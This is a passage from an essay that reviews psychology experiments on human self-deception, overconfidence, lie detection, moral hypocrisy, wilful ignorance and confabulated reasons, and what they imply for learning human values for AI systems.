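The reviewers who read the online essays guessed slightly higher scores for people who had written first, 22.4 against 21.8. Soldà and colleagues pooled the online and laboratory participants who chose their own feedback, and estimated that each extra answer a writer believed was right raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.63. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through the writers' confidence. Writers who had just been paid to think about their mistakes may have become more candid as well as less confident. In the published version, the researchers call the evidence on persuasiveness only "suggestive".

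Writing an essay might also raise confidence for a simpler reason. Someone who has just spent several minutes listing reasons to think she did well will easily remember those reasons when she estimates her score. This explanation fits the Munich experiment less well, because contestants gave their private estimates before they tried to persuade anyone, although some may already have been rehearsing.

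Outside the laboratory, the evidence for the social benefits of overconfidence is mostly correlational. Soldà and colleagues cite a study by Murphy and colleagues, who followed 894 high-school boys over two school years and found that overconfidence about sporting ability predicted a rise in popularity. But boys who overrate their ability may also be more outgoing, which could itself make them popular.

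### Do listeners catch liars?

Trivers's argument depends on listeners being able to tell when somebody is lying, but in laboratories they mostly can't. *In their own words*, a paper on how people detect fraud, summarises a review by Bond and DePaulo of 206 studies with 24,483 judges. The judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

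We can roughly estimate p1 − p2 in the hunter's calculation from these figures. If a self-deceived speaker seems as honest as a truthful one, listeners would wrongly suspect her 39% of the time, compared with 47% for a liar. The gap of 0.08 would save the hunter 2.4, less than the 4 he loses by holding a false belief. If people also punished him half as hard for a sincere boast, he would save another 3.9, and self-deception would benefit him on balance.

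The claim about punishment may therefore matter more than the claim about concealment, which gets most of the attention. But lighter punishment gives sincere boasters an advantage only if people can tell them from liars once the truth is out, and a liar can always claim that he believed what he said.

Signs of lying are also hard to find. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) reports that several decades of studies have not identified a single reliable non-verbal cue. An earlier analysis of 116 studies concluded that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint". This is direct evidence against step 3 of Trivers's argument, at least for the sort of lies people tell in experiments.

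One reply is that even a small advantage could matter to natural selection if people use it thousands of times in a lifetime. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that an accuracy of 54% at detecting lies, averaged over nearly 300 tests, is far too consistent to be luck. The difference between liars and truth-tellers is 0.41 standard deviations, which psychologists would not usually call tiny. The advantage would still have to outweigh the harm done by the false beliefs on those same occasions.

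Another reply is that experiments make lying too easy. Judges usually watch strangers who have little to lose. In ordinary life, people try to deceive spouses, employers and neighbours, who know them well and can check what they say. This is a fair point, but only some of this extra ability to catch lies helps the theory. If the neighbours count the animals the hunter brings home, they will expose his boast whether he believes it or not. Checking facts raises p1 and p2 together. Evolution would favour self-deception only if listeners noticed something about the speaker's state of mind.

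Listeners in these experiments missed about half of the lies. Self-deception probably does not explain this, because the liars knew they were lying.

*The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for signs of lying in the body. In it, 32 young adults in Italy solved logic puzzles, then received random feedback that they were certainly or probably among the best or the worst. Whatever the feedback, they had to answer "yes" when a woman posing as a lie-detection expert asked whether they believed they were among the best.

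Electrodes on participants' fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and arousal. The response was largest when participants contradicted feedback that was certain, smallest when they said what they believed was true, and in between when the feedback was uncertain. Their ratings of how convincing they had been followed the reverse pattern. Facial muscle activity showed no reliable differences.

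Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have let participants partly deceive themselves, which would have reduced the bodily signs of lying without removing them. But the same pattern would appear if nobody deceived themselves. Someone who has heard that she is "probably" among the best is saying something between the truth and a lie when she says that she believes it, so one would expect an in-between response. The study was small, and the researchers analysed only the trials in which participants had rated their own performance as among the best before getting the feedback. It does support the idea that lying affects the body, but the effect showed up in skin conductance, which a listener can't see, and not in the face.

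### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Much overconfidence may be plain bluffing. Van Zant (2021) found that advisers strategically expressed more confidence than they privately had. This doesn't contradict the Munich experiment, since a person can bluff and also come to believe part of the bluff. But boastful statements are weak evidence of self-deception unless researchers also measure private belief. In Munich, confidence rose even in answers that participants knew were confidential.

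The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, argued that the biases they describe are by-products. People like to think well of themselves, they look for arguments on their own side, and they have little access to the unconscious workings of their minds. Together, these tendencies lead people to hold flattering false beliefs, even if such beliefs never helped them deceive others. Mercier also pointed out that self-deception can damage communication, because someone who has lost track of the truth may send the wrong message or let a small lie do serious harm.

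A general fondness for flattering beliefs doesn't explain why confidence should rise when people expect to persuade someone, but Mercier offers an explanation. If people reason by collecting arguments for the side they have to defend, contestants who expected an interview would start collecting reasons to think they did well, and so become more confident. The experiments fit this by-product account about as well as they fit Trivers's. To separate the two, researchers would need to vary how likely listeners are to catch a knowing lie while keeping the reward for persuasion the same. Trivers's theory predicts more self-deception when a knowing lie is riskier, and it isn't clear why the by-product account would.

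Other psychologists think that self-flattering beliefs directly help the person who holds them, by making her happier or more willing to try difficult things. Pinker objects that a false belief is a clumsy way to achieve this. He gives the example of a man who dresses too warmly every day. The man could correct this by setting his thermometer to read five degrees too high, but then he would also leave his potted plants outside on a freezing night. He would do better to keep the thermometer accurate and change his rule about when to put on a sweater.

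Pinker applies the same reasoning to risk. A venture may be worth trying even if it has only a 35% chance of success. A mind that acts only when it expects better than even odds could talk itself into believing that the chance is 70%. But a mind that acts whenever the chance is above 30% would make the same choice and keep its accurate estimate for other purposes. Pinker thinks Trivers's theory escapes this objection, because changing the rule for action wouldn't help fool an audience. Pinker accepts that evolution doesn't always find the neatest design, but an appeal to clumsy design can explain almost any human error after the fact.

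*Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (2026) tested one of these private benefits. Earlier studies had suggested that very overconfident children keep up their performance better on memory tasks. The researchers found the same pattern in 30 children aged six to eight, but traced it to how the children had been grouped. A child who has an unlucky first round looks overconfident because her score falls short of her prediction, and she is likely to improve in the next round whatever she believes. The advantage disappeared when the researchers experimentally changed children's confidence in a second group of 64.

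With only 64 children, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and its results don't apply to happiness or to adults. They also aren't evidence against Trivers, whose theory is about self-deception's effect on audiences rather than on learning. But the experiment does illustrate how easily comparing overconfident people with modest ones can suggest a benefit that doesn't exist, and the study of popular schoolboys relies on such a comparison.

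### What the evolutionary claim adds

People might deceive themselves without having evolved to do so. The experiments in Munich and those by Soldà and colleagues give reasonably good evidence that people privately come to think better of themselves when they can gain by persuading others. This is evidence that self-deception occurs on a definition like Mele's, which requires only a biased belief and not a hidden true one.

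It is much weaker evidence that self-deception is an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A child who notices that adults believe her when she sounds sure of herself could learn the habit without a mechanism evolved for it. The participants were also mostly German and Australian students and American online workers, a narrow sample for a claim about human nature. And if people are as poor at spotting lies in everyday life as they are with strangers in laboratories, the main benefit Trivers proposed may be small.

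Developers who want to specify human values can take self-deception seriously without knowing whether it is an adaptation. But the claim that it occurs doesn't specify the direction of people's errors. The jealous husband in the previous section deceived himself into a belief that made him miserable. If errors like his were as common as flattering ones, the two would tend to cancel out in a large sample. Trivers's theory predicts instead that people err towards beliefs that would help them win over those whose opinion matters to them, and that this bias is stronger where a knowing lie would be risky and a false belief does little harm.

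Trivers's theory and theories based on people's wish to think well of themselves both predict flattering errors, but their predictions differ when modesty is more attractive than confidence. According to Schwardmann and van der Weele, an experiment by Thoma found that men publicly understated their confidence to seem likeable. Thoma didn't measure what they privately believed. If Trivers is right, their private confidence should also have fallen, at least a little, whereas it should not have changed if people simply enjoy thinking well of themselves.

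Almost everybody gains from seeming fair and generous, so on Trivers's theory, most people's errors about those qualities in themselves should be in the same direction. Some groups admire toughness and others don't, so people's errors about how much they value it would differ in direction between groups and might partly cancel out in a mixed sample.

The experiments measured beliefs about test scores, so applying the theory to values goes beyond what they tested. There is probably more room for self-deception about motives, because nobody can look up a person's motives, whereas participants could expect to learn their scores eventually.

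## Evidence that people misjudge their own motives and morals

Several experiments test people's views of their own motives and morals more directly than the experiments on test scores. In each, a participant who gives a flattering answer may be deceiving herself, but she may also be lying to the experimenter or making a mistake unrelated to wanting to look good. It also matters what she is wrong about, because someone who misremembers how much she gave away may still be right about how much she thinks people should give.

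### Tossing a coin and ignoring it

The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked participants to divide two tasks, one with pleasant consequences and one dull, between themselves and another person. In the first study of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), the experimenters didn't mention morality, and 16 of 20 participants took the better task. Only one said afterwards that this was moral. The others acted selfishly but don't seem to have believed they were acting morally.

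In the next study, the experimenters suggested tossing a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce nine or more wins only about 1% of the time. About five people should have won, so about four probably lost the toss and took the better task anyway.

Participants who took the better task after tossing the coin also rated their choice as more moral than did those who took it without a toss. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people misperceive what they did as fair or avoid comparing it with their standards, and found that avoiding the comparison was important. On this account, a woman who loses the toss can take the better task without believing that she won, as long as she doesn't ask herself whether she was fair.

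In a 2002 paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the high ratings came from people who won honestly and had nothing to hide. They found no support for this simpler explanation.

The participants may still have been lying. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, ran three studies with 256 people, using a game in which one person decides how to split money with another who has no say. People were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, concludes that hypocrites "do not deceive themselves". It also reports that hypocrites tended to value conformity, which suggests they wanted to look good to other people. Accepting the coin only when it can be fudged looks like planning, but people could be influenced by a wish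 to keep an excuse available without noticing it. The evidence therefore favours lying over self-deception but doesn't settle the matter.

If these participants were deceiving themselves, they thought they were trying to be fair when they were trying to look fair. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) describes the goal as appearing moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, and argues that fully achieving it requires self-deception. The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) interprets the same findings more kindly. She thinks people may care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives. On her reading, a participant who says she values fairness is telling the truth about her values even if she is wrong about why she tossed the coin.

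*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found mixed evidence about how people excuse themselves. In the study, 150 students judged moral lapses, some of which they imagined committing themselves. They were normally more lenient with themselves than with others. This extra leniency almost disappeared when they had to keep complicated strings of letters and numbers in mind, which would fit the idea that making excuses takes mental effort. But it doubled in students who had first done a tiring colour-naming task, which should also have made effortful thinking harder.

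### Choosing not to know who gets hurt

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. If they took the $6, another participant got $1. If they took the $5, the other participant also got $5. Knowing this, 74% took the $5.

The researchers hid the other person's payoffs from another group. These participants knew there was an even chance that the payoffs were the other way round, in which case taking $6 was better for both people. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't, and most of those took the $6. Among all participants whose interests actually conflicted with the other person's, only 37% made the fair choice.

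Some people may have skipped the click just to save effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in their comment *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, equalized the effort by making participants open one of two folders, marked "reveal" or "do not reveal". They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half of the participants still avoided the information, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made these choices, but many later studies found similar results. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 of them and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies, and some researchers found no effect, including in Norwegian samples and in donation experiments.

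In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% avoided information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Reynolds (2023), in *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?*, found that people who asked for the information were more altruistic than people who simply received it. So the option to avoid information partly separates people who were already generous from people who weren't.

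Someone who doesn't click, like the patient who never collects her test result, can be deceiving herself only about her reason for not looking. That reason may be innocent, so this evidence doesn't show that 40% of people are deceiving themselves.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how often people avoid information for reasons other than protecting their image. In one version of the game, they gave the decision-maker's payoff to a third person, so the decision-maker could look at the information and then do whatever seemed fairest without losing any money. If people avoid the information only to protect their image, everyone in this version should have looked. Across four studies, 62% to 72% avoided the information in the usual game, and 41% to 55% still avoided it in this version.

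People's concern for their image therefore explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance, or 13 to 21 people in every hundred. The rest may have been inattentive, confused or lazy, or may have disliked choosing between two other people. The usual method, which compares how many people avoid the information with how many are selfish when they have it, would have put the share at just over half in three of the same studies. The 2023 version of *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, with 6,421 participants, also concludes that image matters less than one might expect.

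In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2013) raises the further possibility that some participants think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that somebody will otherwise lose out. If so, they are not mistaken about themselves. Their value is "don't knowingly take an unfair share", which is easy to confuse with "make sure others get a fair share". People with either value would sincerely answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they cared about fairness, but only the second value would lead them to click the button.

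### Remembering oneself as more generous

*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people. Each participant made five decisions about how to split money, each with a different stranger. In all but the first experiment, participants also said what they considered a fair split. A few minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them how much they had given on average, and paid them for accuracy.

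People who had given less than they thought fair remembered giving more than they had. In three of the experiments, the error averaged between 0.30 and 0.54 standard deviations. People who had met their own standard of fairness showed no such bias, even if they had given little.

People who gave more than they thought fair didn't remember giving less than they had. They should have if the result came from poor memory alone, without any motive, because someone who can't recall what she gave may guess that she did roughly what she thinks is right.

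Carlson and colleagues then made new participants repeat the choices of earlier ones and told them they weren't responsible for the results. People who had to repeat the choices of someone who had broken her own standard showed no significant bias. However, those whose forced choices broke their own standards still misremembered somewhat, and this bias appeared only among people who felt responsible despite being told they weren't. Participants weren't randomly assigned to feel responsible, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

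Some participants may have known the truth and given up part of their bonus to look better. Carlson and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the choices were anonymous and participants knew that the experimenter could check their answers. They also found little or no link between the errors and a general tendency to give socially desirable answers. This experiment gives the best evidence of self-deception in this section. But participants' errors were about their own past conduct. They had already said what they thought was fair, and the researchers could predict who would misremember only by taking those statements seriously. If people didn't hold the standards they stated, it is hard to see why breaking them would affect memory.

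The evidence that cheats deceive themselves about their ability is weaker. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment like the ones by Chance and colleagues. They asked 64 Chinese students to judge which side of a picture contained more dots, and gave some of them an answer key for the first test. Students with the key scored 13.50 out of 20 on that test, against 8.23 for the others. The students who had been given the key predicted that they would score 12.65 on the second test, but they scored 7.15.

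Yet students who had never seen an answer key also overpredicted their scores, guessing 10.97 and scoring 7.43. Their overconfidence was nearly two-thirds as large as that of the cheats. The cheats' extra two points of overconfidence could come from self-deception about how they had earned their first score, or just from the effect of a recent high score on their next guess.

When the same students later repeated the series of tests, the experimenters told them after the second and third tests that they had scored below average. On the fourth test, the cheats predicted 8.97 and scored 8.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the fourth test of the first series, without this feedback, they had predicted 11.24 and scored 8.32. In a second experiment, seeing their real scores corrected students' predictions better than vague criticism did. These results are encouraging, but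 people who hear that they did badly should lower their predictions whether or not they were deceiving themselves. The students had also had more practice by the time they got the feedback.

Research on cheating has a wider reliability problem. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 statistical results from 99 articles and found signs that many studies were unpublished and that few of the published findings would replicate.

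### Errors about morality itself

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, each on a scale from one to seven. On average, participants rated themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44.

Part of this gap is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so it makes sense to rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale. To work out how much caution was justified, Tappin and McKay checked how closely each participant's self-ratings matched other people's self-ratings. For moral traits the match was close, so participants who considered themselves honest had good reason to think that most people were honest too. Each extra point of desirability in a moral trait raised participants' ratings of themselves by 0.76 points and their ratings of the average person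 by only 0.21. Caution could explain about 0.04 points of the difference. By this measure, 90% of the 270 people in the main analysis irrationally inflated their moral traits compared with other people's. The figure was 81% for traits such as competence and determination, and 50% for sociability.

Tappin and McKay's study can't show that 90% of people are wrong about their own morals, because it used people's descriptions of themselves to estimate what the average person is like. If everybody overstated their own honesty by the same amount, the method wouldn't detect it. Tappin and McKay attribute the error to people judging others too harshly, and they suggest that even this may be sensible, since trusting a dishonest stranger could do more harm than distrusting an honest one. They also found no link between self-esteem and how much people overrated their morals relative to others', which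 is evidence against the idea that people do it to feel good about themselves.

Two experiments that Spiekermann describes come closer to showing an error about values. James Konow paid people to stuff envelopes. Everyone completed the same number of letters, but Konow arbitrarily paid some people more per letter. He then let the higher-paid people divide the joint earnings with a lower-paid partner, and they kept 59% on average.

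Konow then asked the same people to divide money between two strangers who had worked for the same unequal rates. The deciders had nothing to gain this time, yet many gave more to the better-paid stranger. Konow found this bias in 39% of the deciders, after leaving out those whose choices didn't fit his theory. People who hadn't first divided money for themselves split the strangers' earnings equally. Some of the deciders seem to have talked themselves into a rule that justified what they had taken. They may also have sympathised with the stranger in their own position, or wanted to look consistent.

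In the other experiment, by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one person proposed how to split $10 and another could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Among proposers, 81% thought letting the coin decide was fair, compared with 51% of the people receiving the offers. Facts about the coin can't settle which group was right, but the 30-point gap suggests that people's view of what is fair depends partly on what they stand to gain. Bad memory can't explain the results of either experiment, and both concern the kind of judgement that developers would want an AI system to learn.

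### Charity, medicine, education and politics

In their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler make the much broader claim that whole institutions serve motives that people don't acknowledge. Students say they go to university to learn, but a degree also shows employers that they are clever, hard-working and willing to conform. Families buy medical care partly to show that they care about each other, which could explain why they buy so much treatment that does little for health. Voters say they want good policies, but they often put more effort into showing loyalty to their side than into finding out which policies work.

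People who give to charity usually say they want to do good. Simler and Hanson point out that people give more when others are watching or when a friend asks. They prefer to help people who are nearby or whom they can picture, and they rarely check what their money achieves. In one survey, people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This behaviour makes more sense if donors want to seem kind and generous than if they mainly want to do good, because their friends will notice the gift and probably never ask about the results.

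Each of these habits also has a more innocent explanation. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so people may imagine one bird covered in oil and pay to help it. Comparing charities is hard work, and Exley and Kessler found that many people won't make even a small effort to get information when their image isn't at stake. People who give because a friend asked may dislike saying no, and might readily admit it. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (2014) suggests that many people give because others expect it or they expect it of themselves. The donor from the first section could fit any of these explanations.

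The theory can also explain too much. On this theory, a man who gives publicly wants admiration, and one who gives anonymously wants to admire himself or expects the secret to get out. A man who ignores the evidence about charities doesn't care about the poor, and one who studies it carefully wants to look clever. Since the theory fits whatever a donor does, the donor's behaviour isn't evidence for it. To test it, researchers have to remove the hidden motive and see whether the behaviour goes away. When Exley and Kessler did this for wilful ignorance, about two-thirds or more of the behaviour remained. Simler and Hanson mostly give examples without such a test, so they may overestimate how much hidden motives matter.

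Another problem is that what an institution does for society may differ from what the people in it want. Universities may help employers pick good workers even if every student enrolled out of love for the subject. Parental love helped our ancestors' genes survive, but a father who sits up with a sick child isn't secretly thinking about his genes. Simler and Hanson could answer that what people would give up reveals their motives. Many students would presumably choose the degree without the lessons over the lessons without the degree. That is good evidence that they want the degree, but plenty of them would say so if asked, in which case the motive isn't hidden.

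Simler and Hanson are probably right that a wish to look good affects many kinds of behaviour, including charitable giving. It is still an open question whether this wish is usually the main motive, and whether people are usually unaware of it.

### How large is the error, and how common?

The experiments that separate motivated errors from other errors find the motivated kind in a minority of people. In Exley and Kessler's studies, 13% to 21% of participants avoided information to protect their image, and some of them may have done so knowingly. In two of the experiments by Carlson and colleagues, about 7% and 18% of all participants broke their own standard and misremembered in their own favour, and a few of them would have done so by chance. Konow's figure of 39% is higher, but it excludes some participants and may include people who were only trying to be consistent.

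In any one situation where the truth is unflattering, perhaps 5% to 20% of people deceive themselves in a way that these methods can detect. This is a rough estimate, because the experiments measured different things. The average error across everyone is correspondingly small, at 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations in the three experiments where Carlson and colleagues compared people's giving with their own standards.

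The direction of the bias is much clearer than its size. People who fell short of their standards remembered themselves as more generous than they had been, while people who exceeded them remembered accurately. Konow's deciders favoured the rule that had paid them, and Bicchieri and Chavez's proposers approved of the coin that was likely to benefit them. None of these experiments found an unflattering error of similar size to offset these. Premise 2 therefore has reasonable support, although the bias comes mostly from people who have something to excuse.

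It is less clear how far the estimate applies outside the laboratory. Most participants were students or online workers, mainly in Europe and the United States, and they were deciding about small sums for strangers they would never meet. People may remember a serious wrong more accurately because it upsets them, or less accurately because they have a stronger reason to forget it. The experiments also did not test whether the people who misremember their selfishness are the same ones who avoid information or bend the rules of fairness. Most people may know themselves fairly well if these are the same people, but if they are different people, almost everyone may be deceiving themselves about something.

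## Made-up reasons, and how well people know why they choose

People can be wrong about why they did something even when they have nothing to excuse. Suppose someone asks a woman why she enjoyed a party, and she says she liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, doubt that she learned this by introspection. She may have asked herself why anyone enjoys a party, thought of a plausible answer, and checked that none of her worst enemies were there. In that case her answer would be sincere and might well be correct, but she would have inferred it rather than observed it in her own mind.

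On this view, people explain their own behaviour with theories about what usually causes what, some from their culture and some from experience. They tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Otherwise they name something that sounds more likely, and may feel just as sure of it.

### Stockings, a job applicant and a snow shovel

In the best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

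Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the influence because they didn't want to look silly, and that the hidden influences in their experiments may have been only part of the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to tell us in the stocking case. For example, a shopper might correctly report that she chose the last pair because it felt smoother, without knowing that it felt smoother because she touched it last.

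An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows is more informative, because it measured how accurate people's explanations were. Women read a long file on someone applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated the applicant. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They compared the ratings for different versions of the file to work out how much each detail affected them. The readers also said how much each detail had influenced them.

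Their explanations of how they had judged the applicant's intelligence were very accurate. The correlation between the reported and real effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Their explanations of the other three judgements were almost useless, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they expected her to be, and 0.11 for how flexible.

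Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports, both where the reports were good (0.98 for intelligence) and where they were bad. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories. They proposed counting an accurate explanation as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

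These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. Most of the topics they chose gave participants no reason to protect their pride, so vanity is a poor explanation for the mistakes.

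The split-brain patient in the first section made up a reason for walking away. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a similar case in 1978. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to control his epilepsy. The researchers showed the left half a chicken claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he saw. One hand pointed to a chicken and the other to a shovel. The left half, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

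Gazzaniga came to think that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations like this. The patients show that a brain can produce a reason fluently, without seeming to guess, when it lacks the real one. But researchers have studied only a few such patients, all with a history of severe epilepsy, and the operation had cut the speaking half of the brain off from the information it needed to answer correctly. In a healthy brain, the other half might have passed that information along.

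### Swapped faces and swapped opinions

In choice blindness experiments, healthy people make up reasons for their choices. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which 120 people each chose one face from each of 15 pairs and the experimenter secretly swapped three of each person's choices. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had noticed. It made no difference whether the two women in a pair looked alike.

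Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped choices with their reasons for real ones. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, while others gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had chosen. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman claimed to have picked her because she smiled, so the answer still contained at least part of the original reason.

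Similar tricks work with other choices. When Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas, people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers on moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. In a similar experiment during a Swedish election campaign, voters noticed no more than 22% of the political answers the researchers had altered. The section on training AI on human judgements discusses choice blindness among people who rate AI answers.

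All these figures depend on the assumption that people who notice a swap will mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested that assumption. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and gave them a sheet with all the pairs. Participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and rarely picked a pair that the computer had not swapped.

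Ten people had never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine of them said they had thought the pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had come up with reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew they hadn't chosen that picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

Some participants may have looked at the pair again afterwards and worked out which picture they must have chosen. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they did not report, which suggests surprise. But a wider pupil, like the skin response in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiment, may occur without awareness.

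The evidence for silent noticing was weaker with faces, which the original experiment also used. A second group of 23 people objected to 60% of the swaps and later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to. But the memory test must have missed some swaps that people noticed, because they picked out only 53% of the ones they had objected to aloud.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that people weren't just afraid to speak up. Still, telling a researcher that he has handed over the wrong photograph would be awkward, and Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Choice blindness probably does happen, but less often than the original figures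 suggest.

Choice blindness also seems to be less common when people care about the choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites studies in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults caught more changes to opinions they held strongly. In another study, people caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. The values people would most want an AI system to respect are presumably ones they hold strongly, so the experiments with strangers' faces may be weak evidence about them.

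The swapped moral and political answers are closer to the subject of values, but some people seem to have changed their opinions after reading the altered answers. If a woman comes to agree with an altered answer, her argument for it may be an honest account of what she now thinks, even though she is wrong about what she thought a minute ago. Her change of mind would still worry anyone who planned to train an AI system on her first answer.

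### Condemning an act without a reason

The most famous evidence that people make up reasons for their moral judgements comes from a study that Jonathan Haidt and colleagues wrote up in 2000. They told 31 students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. The pair use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was acceptable. An interviewer then argued against each objection, pointing out, for example, that there was no risk of pregnancy. By the end, 32% found it acceptable, and many of the others said they couldn't explain why they still condemned it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and he took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings, with reasons added later.

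In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was. The claim that nothing bad would come of it scored only 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 believed that it would harm the siblings or people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students who had been inconsistent said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

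In a third study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason to object. Only 14 students both accepted that the act was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it hurts someone. Ten of them said the act was acceptable, and the researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her mind about the siblings, another changed hers about the principle, and a third explained that he had only been describing what society thinks. That left one student, about 2% of the sample, who kept condemning the act without a reason.

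This is strong evidence that Haidt's method exaggerated the problem, but 2% is probably too low an estimate of how often people make up moral reasons. Someone who finds incest revolting may expect harm because she has already decided that it is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that many of their students could have reasoned in this order, but they count such a belief as a genuine reason if the student really holds it. This is a fair reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but it leaves open whether the reasons produced the judgement. Counting only the 14 students who lacked a reason is also more informative, since the other 39 could not have met the researchers' definition of dumbfounding. Most of the 14 made the judgement that their principles implied.

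### When people know why they choose

The best evidence that people understand their own choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In the first two, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so they couldn't click straight through.

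The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered to each person. In the standard model, people give every attribute a weight and choose the home with the higher total:

value of a home = (weight on size × size) + (weight on kitchen × kitchen) + ...

Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A renter who weights size at 0.75 and the kitchen at 0.2 values A at 0.715 and B at 0.46, so she takes A. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, she would value A at 0.41 and B at 0.68, and take B. One choice reveals little about her weights, but a computer can find the weights that best fit 100 choices.

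People don't always choose this way. Some consider only one attribute. Others treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts, alone and in combination, and found that only 40% of participants used the full method. Earlier studies had assumed everyone did, which may have made people seem less aware of how they chose than they were.

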